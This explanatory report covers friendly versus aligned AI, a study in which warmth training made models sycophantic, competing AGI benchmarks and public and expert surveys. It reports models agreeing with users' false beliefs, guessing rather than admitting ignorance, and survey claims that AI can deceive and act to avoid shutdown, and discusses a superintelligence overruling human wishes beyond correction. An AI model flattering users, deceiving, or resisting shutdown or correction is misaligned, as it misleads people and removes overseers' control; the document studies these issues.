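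Researchers use the new term in a broad and a narrow sense. Häggström uses the broad sense when he defines the field's aim as giving advanced AI goals that fit "our desire for human flourishing", which is close to friendliness as Yudkowsky and Tegmark define it. In the narrow sense, the aim is only for AI to do what its developers or users intend.

Fred's boxes illustrate the difference. If he asks for box A, an obedient machine gives him box A. An AI aligned with his intentions infers that he wants the diamond and gives him box B. If the diamond belongs to his neighbour, the second AI has still done what Fred intended, but a friendly AI would have to consider the neighbour too. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* distinguishes only between "what we want it to do" and "what we tell it to", and the word "we" obscures the possibility that people want incompatible things.

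The two ideas also give developers different amounts of power. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers of a friendly AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Under the narrow definition of alignment, a company could align an AI perfectly with its own plans even if those plans harmed everyone else. When a model is described as "well aligned", readers therefore need to know whose goals it is aligned with.

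Friendliness also has a danger, because an AI that acts on what people would want may refuse what they actually ask for. Yudkowsky thought humans should rarely overrule one another in this way, since they are too ready to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He was more willing to let a superintelligence do so, because he thought carrying out a dangerous wish could amount to murder. But if the superintelligence's predictions were wrong, people would have lost the power to correct it. An AI that follows its developers' intentions is easier to correct, if the developers have good intentions and notice the mistake.

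### "Friendly" in the everyday sense

Outside this debate, most people probably take "friendly" to mean pleasant. The University of Oxford's news article *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) uses the word this way to describe chatbots that researchers had trained to sound warm. The experiment shows how a pleasant manner can be bad for the people it is meant to please.

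In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each warm model with its original on 500 questions each about general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories.

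The final version of the study appeared in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, report that the original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

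| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users "sycophancy". The study's abstract gives an overall effect of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than the average of 7.4 points for questions with nothing added.

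On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematical reasoning, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Models of similar ability thus differed in how often they gave bad medical information or endorsed a conspiracy theory. This fits the view that ability alone does not determine how a system treats people. It is only indirect evidence about goals, however, because the researchers changed the models' style and measured their answers.

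Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any extra training would have caused the errors, by training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer than the originals, so warmth is a more likely cause than retraining in general. But the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, and all five models date from 2024, so newer ones might respond differently.

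The results do not rule out an AI that is both warm and reliable. A good doctor can be kind and still deliver bad news, and developers might train a model to do the same. But developers who relied on the usual checks could easily miss the problem. In a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the warm versions did about as well as the originals.

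## Attempts to measure where narrow, general and superintelligent AI begin

If narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, a good enough test should show where one ends and the next begins. Researchers have proposed many measures, and this section explains four: the reward a system could earn in every possible environment, its rank against skilled people, the completeness of its mental abilities, and how efficiently it learns something new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares the last three and concludes that each measures a different quantity.

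### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for intelligence in a 2007 paper. They wrote of "universal intelligence" because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" a standard, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In words, their definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

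Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with information and rewards, such as a video game with points. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could simulate the environment. Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.

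Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 10 and 13 bits, so that the second counted for an eighth as much as the first. An agent that earned 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second would score 0.9 × 2^(−10), or about 0.00088. An agent that earned 0.5 in both would score about 0.00055, so it would count as less intelligent even though it could cope with both.

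The full formula covers infinitely many environments, so an agent needs breadth to score well. A program that could only play chess would score almost nothing, because the rules of chess take a long program to describe and so have a tiny weight. The formula combines breadth and performance in one number and sets no threshold for AGI or superintelligence. It also does not account for how much computing an agent uses.

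Nobody can calculate any model's exact score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the shortest description of every one. The length of that description also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning the formula into a test would require solving practical problems.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization* also objects that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across so many environments. This objection is stronger against the phrase "all computable environments" than against the formula itself, which gives simple environments most of the weight. An agent could therefore get most of the available score without mastering the complicated ones.

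### Breadth and performance as two scales

In their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems on two scales, breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance has six levels, most of which compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates from Chinese, for example, is compared with adults who can do the same, not with the whole population. The examples in the table come from the paper.

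| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through a website |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None in 2023 |
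| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

Superintelligence occupies a single cell of the grid. The three-stage ladder has to rank an unbeatable chess engine below a chatbot that writes mediocre poems, but the grid doesn't, because the engine and the chatbot differ on both scales.

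AGI, however, covers every general system from the Emerging level upwards, so someone using the grid could say AGI has existed since ChatGPT. But Morris and colleagues thought most earlier ideas of AGI corresponded to the Competent level, which no public system had reached. Both answers come from the same paper, so "AGI according to DeepMind" is ambiguous unless the level is given.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that the paper also doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to measure human skill at them. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". The grid excludes physical tasks but includes learning new skills.

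Leading models have improved a great deal since Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Emerging level's description, "somewhat better than an unskilled human", no longer fits that performance. The same model scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on a test of operating ordinary computer software. Its overall level, whether Competent, Expert or something else, depends on a list of tasks that Morris and colleagues don't provide.

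### Ten mental abilities

Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors did provide a list. Their 2025 paper, *A Definition of AGI*, requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people. The test has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

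- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, for holding information in mind during a task
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories accurately
- processing images
- processing sound
- speed

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives totals of 27% for GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for GPT-5 (2025). It reports that such models did well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but badly at speed and at storing long-term memories. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. A chatbot with this profile can solve a hard equation but won't remember doing so the next day unless other software supplies a record.

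The total shows that a model has gaps, but not where they are. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth would score 90%. If the missing ability were long-term storage, an employer might find it less useful in some jobs than a system that scored 80% in every domain. A score of 57% also doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, because the remaining points may be much harder to gain.

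The score stops at 100%, so it can't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. It also leaves out physical skill. A more serious problem is that the ten domains come from research on people. Someone who reads well can almost always remember what they read yesterday, but a machine may have one ability without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a reason to test the abilities separately. Critics also object to intelligence testing itself. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that tests of general intelligence capture current cultural values and conditions, so high scores for today's schoolchildren would not prove that they are more intelligent than adults of the past.

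### Learning unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests measure learning instead of accumulated skill. François Chollet, who devised them, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Suppose a program needs ten million games of chess to reach the level a child reaches after a hundred. The program may later play better than the child, but it has learned less efficiently.

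In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

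*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around the tests, describes how the organisers checked that people could solve the earlier puzzles. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten ordinary members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. These checks show that some people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person would score 100%.

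Machines have caught up quickly. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test launched, according to The Decoder. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But the 100% score depends on how the testers connected the model to the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models, scored only 70.3% with the standard setup.

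Between requests, a model in the standard setup keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The setup can matter more than how long a model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the September model at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but were all at least 96.7% in the adapted setup, even with reasoning effort set to none.

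In July, OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in official testing. The Decoder reports that, in OpenAI's view, tests always measure the surrounding software as well as the model. The adapted setup is also closer to the human test in one respect, because people could remember their previous moves. ARC Prize replied that a common setup allows fair comparisons, and it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

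The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. In ARC Prize's list of best results, GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%, but with the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. Comparisons that mix the two setups can also mislead readers about progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's earlier coverage, which had compared GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%.

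"Efficiently" has several meanings too. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapted setup and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. By this measure it learned the games more efficiently than people did. It was much less efficient financially, because each run cost at least $17,000, whereas people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

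The tests leave out factual knowledge, physical skill and any memory lasting longer than a game. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. A system can also do fairly well on the puzzles without having broad abilities. A small network with 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, though it presumably can't hold a conversation. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model for text and images, scored 1.9% on a different leaderboard, ARC Prize's own results.

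Human engineering contributes to the scores as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access and on limited hardware. Several copies of an openly available language model wrote and tested solutions to the puzzles, and another process revised them. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, not to any one component. Chollet's definition discounts what a system knows before it attempts a task, so the more knowledge its engineers supply, the less a high score reveals about its own ability to learn.

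### One model under all four measures

GPT-6.2 Astra is a good test case because the record of the Astra models is uneven. The September version, GPT-6 Astra, has done mathematics that few people could do. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best figure of 240. It also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years.

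Yet in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that when GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort could not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time rather than declining to answer. This is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. In October the firm had put the same rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so language models can avoid frequent guessing.

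The four measures treat these facts very differently:

| Measure | Effect of the mathematical proofs | Effect of the wrong guesses | Verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Unknown | Unknown | None, because nobody can calculate the score |
| Google DeepMind grid | Raise its level at mathematics | Lower its level at answering factual questions | AGI at the Emerging level; probably Competent, depending on the tasks |
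| Ten-domain score | None beyond full marks for mathematics | Cost points for accurate retrieval | Not AGI if it still lacks long-term storage |
| ARC-AGI tests | None | None | Human level on the adapted setup; short of it on the standard one |

The verdict from the grid is a judgment rather than a published rating. The ten-domain verdict is also conditional, because Hendrycks and colleagues' paper covers models only up to GPT-5. A model with no points for storing long-term memories can't score above 90%. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes and search earlier parts of its work in Codex, the company's programming tool, much as a person with amnesia might use a diary. Someone who counts these tools as memory would award Astra some of the missing points, unless the test covers only the model itself.

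*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reached a similar result with evidence from 2024 and 2025. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a profile of mental abilities and on learning efficiency did not, and one based on economic work could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might classify the definitions differently. The paper also relied on the 24% ARC-AGI result from the 2025 contest, but the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%.

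### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas repeats the argument in Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for Scientific American. It runs as follows:

1. Generality is independent of the level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest large language models were barely articulate but general.
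2. Predicting the next word in any text requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.
3. A model that learns to do this can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, including ones its developers never trained it for.
4. Such a model is therefore general, even if it does many of the tasks badly.

The argument's strength is its literal use of the word "general." People who deny that a system is general because it makes mistakes are usually objecting to how well it performs, not to the range of tasks it can do.

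The third step is the easiest to question, because language and reasoning are separate in people. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation, and that they can use other software where they are weak. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* objects that language isn't enough to pass Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. That would matter if AGI had to include physical tasks, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped them after machines kept struggling to handle objects.

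Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues defended a similar position in *Nature* in 2026, arguing that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects one machine to equal the best human in every field, but a weaker one to the complaint that models lack an ability nearly every person has, such as remembering what happened last week.

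In September 2026, OpenAI claimed less than many headlines suggested. Its launch post introduces GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence" and doesn't call it AGI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, went further at a press briefing. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

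The best evidence for Brockman's view is the range of tasks Astra performed in OpenAI's demonstration. It formatted a legal contract and built a three-dimensional game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court, which is more than any narrow program can do. But Brockman gave no threshold, so nobody can check whether Astra passed it.

### The case that it has not

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how current models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer even simple questions. He said it would be more compact than a human mind and would learn better from much less text. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence and the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that models could not store new long-term memories.

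Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a partial answer to Bach. Within a game, the model learned the rules in fewer actions than most people. But it had already learned from an enormous amount of training material, and the games last minutes or hours, not months. A new employee also keeps what she learns, while the model would have to be retrained to do so.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, emphasises creativity. He has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and lacks a creative spark. His experience is good evidence about his own work, but most definitions of AGI require a machine to equal people, not to surpass an expert. The results on prime numbers are also hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra can only speed up familiar work. Goertzel could answer that mathematics is a special case because a model can try many approaches and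 a computer can check the proofs, whereas nobody can check the value of a new theory of history in the same way.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's ARC-AGI results are impressive but not proof of AGI. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize described Astra as meaningful progress towards general ability but did not claim that it was AGI.

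In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) goes further and argues that larger models have only produced "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk accepts that they cover a wide range of tasks, but requires a system to adapt to a new problem without people choosing its settings, and to change its own structure when the problem calls for it. A language model doesn't become a decision tree when a problem suits one, but a human brain doesn't either, so the second requirement is an odd one for human-level intelligence.

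### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers reject the question of where general AI begins. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". In her view, different problems need different abilities, and some of these abilities conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If the same is true of machines, no single score can rank minds, and there is no point at which intelligence becomes "general".

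In the 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and hides choices about whose needs AI should serve. They recommend multiple specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people. Doctors and patients can discuss and test a goal such as detecting a particular cancer earlier in rural clinics, whereas the goal of reaching AGI leaves the important decisions to whoever defines it.

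*AI Must Embrace Specialization*, published in February 2026, argues that even people are not general. Humans evolved to be good at what mattered for survival. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant because we compare him with other people, but ordinary computers play far better. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every possible problem. It concludes that, with the same resources, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will usually do them better.

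Its proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also do tasks that people cannot. The suggested measure is how fast the system adapts to new tasks.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

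This reply is correct about possible problems, but most of them interest nobody. The "no free lunch" theorem has the same limitation, because it averages over all problems equally, including ones with no pattern to learn. It doesn't rule out a system that is good at every task people care about. The proposed replacement also needs a list, since someone has to decide what is "important".

The case for dropping the term "AGI" is stronger as practical advice than as a claim that general ability doesn't exist. A hospital choosing software needs to know how often it misses a tumour, and knowing whether it counts as AGI won't help. But people who plan for machines that could take over most office work would probably have to invent another word for them if they gave up "AGI".

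### Which disagreements evidence could settle

A long trial of learning on the job would test Bach's objection. Researchers could give a model and several new employees the same unfamiliar work, such as running an archive with its own cataloguing rules, for six months, and forbid engineers to retrain the model. If the model's mistakes declined as quickly as the employees' did, and it still had what it had learned at the end, the objection would be much weaker. If the model kept repeating its early mistakes, the objection would be stronger. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the model could keep notes.

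Creativity is harder to test, but not impossible. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. A model that did well would weaken Goertzel's case, especially if it also produced ideas that researchers in several fields used. If models continued to succeed only where a computer can check the answer, that would support Goertzel and Marcus.

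If the argument for specialisation is also right about AI, specialised systems should usually beat general ones of equal cost at the tasks they were built for. Companies and researchers could test this in medicine, law and engineering. If one general model kept winning, specialisation would be poor advice for developers, whatever the correct description of human intelligence. AGI might still be possible if specialised systems kept winning, but it would be an expensive way to get most work done.

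None of these results would necessarily change Agüera y Arcas's conclusion, because a model that failed the archive trial could still attempt an open-ended range of tasks, which is all he requires. He and Bach could agree on exactly how a model performed and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because he uses "general" to mean breadth alone, while Bach also expects efficient learning. More testing wouldn't settle which use of the word is correct, whether AGI must include physical work, or whether a model's notes and software count as part of the model.

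People can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the test conditions with each result. Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Gopnik could all accept that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one.

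## What surveys and wording experiments show about understanding

Specialists who argue about AGI usually know that other people define it differently, but members of the public may never have seen a definition. Surveys can show what people associate with the terms and how many researchers know them, and experiments can show whether the wording changes respondents' answers.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

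In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and let them answer in their own words. About three in ten named chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Others mentioned images and videos (7%), generative AI and large language models (6%), the internet or technology in general (4%), or search engines (3%), and 4% gave a negative opinion of AI.

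People are therefore much more likely to think first of a product they can use today than of a fictional robot. But their first thought doesn't show how they define AI. Someone who thinks first of a robin when they hear "bird" still knows that penguins are birds, and someone who says "ChatGPT" may know that a chess program is AI too. The answer also doesn't show whether they consider ChatGPT narrow, general or superintelligent. None of the five terms has its own category among the answers that at least 3% of people gave, although Pew's coders may have counted "neural networks" under generative AI.

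The share of Americans who say they have heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and 96% say they have heard at least a little. Hearing about AI doesn't mean understanding it, so the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, included a knowledge test in a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, groups people by how many of 16 questions about AI's current abilities they got right. The high group (24%) got at least 12, the middle group (61%) got 8 to 11, and the low group (15%) got 7 or fewer.

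Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate languages, and that it cannot run a successful company. Just under half correctly judged whether it can deceive people, and fewer knew that AI systems can act to avoid a shutdown. The scores depend on the pollster's answer key, which also treats the claim that AI cannot experience genuine emotions as fact. Most people agreed with that claim, but philosophers would dispute it more than the one about translation.

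People's descriptions of their own knowledge predicted their scores poorly. Of the high scorers, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI. People who called themselves advanced or expert tended to have opinions about AI development similar to those of the low scorers. Asking people how much they have heard about AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they know.

People may also have different things in mind when they answer the same question. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 American adults in October 2025. Respondents judged whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic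 they had never used.

Overall, 50% agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. The survey did not assign people to think about society, so those who did may already have been more sceptical. Second Raven was also promoting its own interview method. Even so, a single figure for public opinion of "AI" combined opinions about different things.

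### When the public expects AGI and superintelligence

The Sentience Institute, which tracks public attitudes to AI, asked 1,099 American adults to guess how many years it would be before somebody created the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. The survey ran between May and July 2023 as a supplement to the institute's regular Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that they deliberately left the three terms undefined because they wanted people's own reactions to them.

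*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports median estimates of two years until AGI, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. Most definitions of AGI require at least roughly human ability, so AGI should not arrive three years before human-level AI.

The simplest explanation is that many people did not know how much "AGI" was supposed to include. "General" can mean "ordinary" or "not specialised", as in a general store. Someone who took general AI to be the everyday kind would naturally expect it soon. But the same medians could have come about in other ways:

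- **A looser definition of AGI.** On Google DeepMind's grid, an AGI at the Emerging level is no better than a somewhat capable beginner, so it would come before human-level AI. Few members of the public are likely to have had this in mind.
- **A stricter idea of "human-level".** The phrase may suggest a machine that resembles a person in every way, with a body and feelings, which would take longer to build than one that only thinks well.
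- **Round numbers.** People who guess in years tend to choose figures such as 1, 2, 5 and 10. A small difference in opinion could then move the median straight from two to five.
- **Missing answers.** The medians leave out everyone who said that a technology would never exist, and these may be different people for each term.

The last possibility could produce the strange order even if nobody was confused. Suppose two people expect both AGI and human-level AI in two years. Three others expect human-level AI in five, ten and ten years, but think AGI will never come because they set a higher standard for it. The median for human-level AI is five years, while the median for AGI is two because only the first two people gave a date for it. Yet none of the five expects AGI before human-level AI.

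The Sentience Institute has published the individual answers, so researchers could check how many people put AGI first, though they would need to allow for careless answers. In the same survey, 71% of those with an opinion supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the statement was reversed. Those shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some people agreed with both statements.

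Later AIMS results don't settle the matter. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a wave from late 2024, but it lists forecasts only for when AI will be sentient and when its welfare will be an important social issue, with no new date for AGI.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a poll that gave people descriptions instead of the names "AGI" and "superintelligence". "Expert-level AI" could pursue complex goals by itself and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients and drafting contracts. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the poll, 49% of people expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman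 AI within five.

This time the order makes sense, so people seem able to tell the two levels apart when someone explains them. The explanations may have influenced the forecasts, though. The description of superhuman AI told people that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Bryson Gillette still found that few people expected such a quick transition, so most did not simply repeat what they had read.

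These figures are also very close to the 2023 medians of two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. If people had kept to the dates they gave in 2023, by late 2025 they would have expected AGI almost immediately. People who say "two years" may just mean "soon". However, the two polls used different terms and samples, and only the AIMS medians left out people who answered "never".

### How people connect ability, aims and feelings

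The 2023 AIMS supplement also has some evidence on whether people separate what an AI can do from what it aims at and what it feels. People rated how far the language models of the time had each of 14 capacities, such as being rational, seeking power and having feelings. Pauketat and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. They found three groups. The number beside each capacity is its loading, which is closer to 1 the more closely the capacity follows its group:

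| Group | Capacities that followed it most closely |
|---|---|
| Thinking and relating to people | Keeping goals that are safe for humans (0.87), being rational (0.85), being friendly with humans (0.85), thinking analytically (0.79) |
| Directing itself | Seeking power (0.86), having its own motivations (0.85), deciding its own goals (0.74) |
| Feeling | Having feelings (0.67), experiencing emotions (0.64) |

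These respondents treated feelings as separate from reasoning, whereas many popular introductions attribute emotions to the most capable machines. The respondents also didn't connect friendliness with feelings, so a person could rate ChatGPT as friendly without thinking that it felt any affection.

Respondents did not separate ability from good aims in the same way. Those who thought a model was rational also tended to think it was friendly and had safe goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, we can't assume that an intelligent system has good aims. But people who liked ChatGPT may have rated it highly on every good trait, and the models they knew in 2023 were in fact both fairly clever and polite. The ratings therefore don't show whether anyone inferred good aims from intelligence.

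The public is less certain about AI consciousness than most explainers are. In the late-2024 wave of the AIMS survey, 17% of a nationally representative sample believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure. The survey defined "sentient" as able to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering, so unfamiliarity with the word probably doesn't explain all of the doubt.

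### What researchers know

Many people who work on AI don't use this vocabulary either. In December 2024, the AI researcher Leo Gao asked people in the hall at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whether they knew what "AGI" stood for. Of the 38 people he counted, 24 (63%) did. A few of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one said "amazon general intelligence".

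Gao's count was informal and small. Even if the people he met were a random sample of those at the conference, the true figure could be from about 47% to 77%. Some may have said no to get away from a stranger, or to hear what he would say next. The question also tested only whether people knew what the letters meant, not whether they knew how capable an AGI has to be.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students about terms from AI safety research. Two of the terms, Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" (about the intermediate goals that different AIs would share) and Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", come from the debate about friendly AI. A third, "scalable oversight", means ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

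| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract overstates the gap. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. For example, 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or had only heard of them.

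A vocabulary quiz would have underestimated the experts, because people can have thought of an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is a large part of what the term means.

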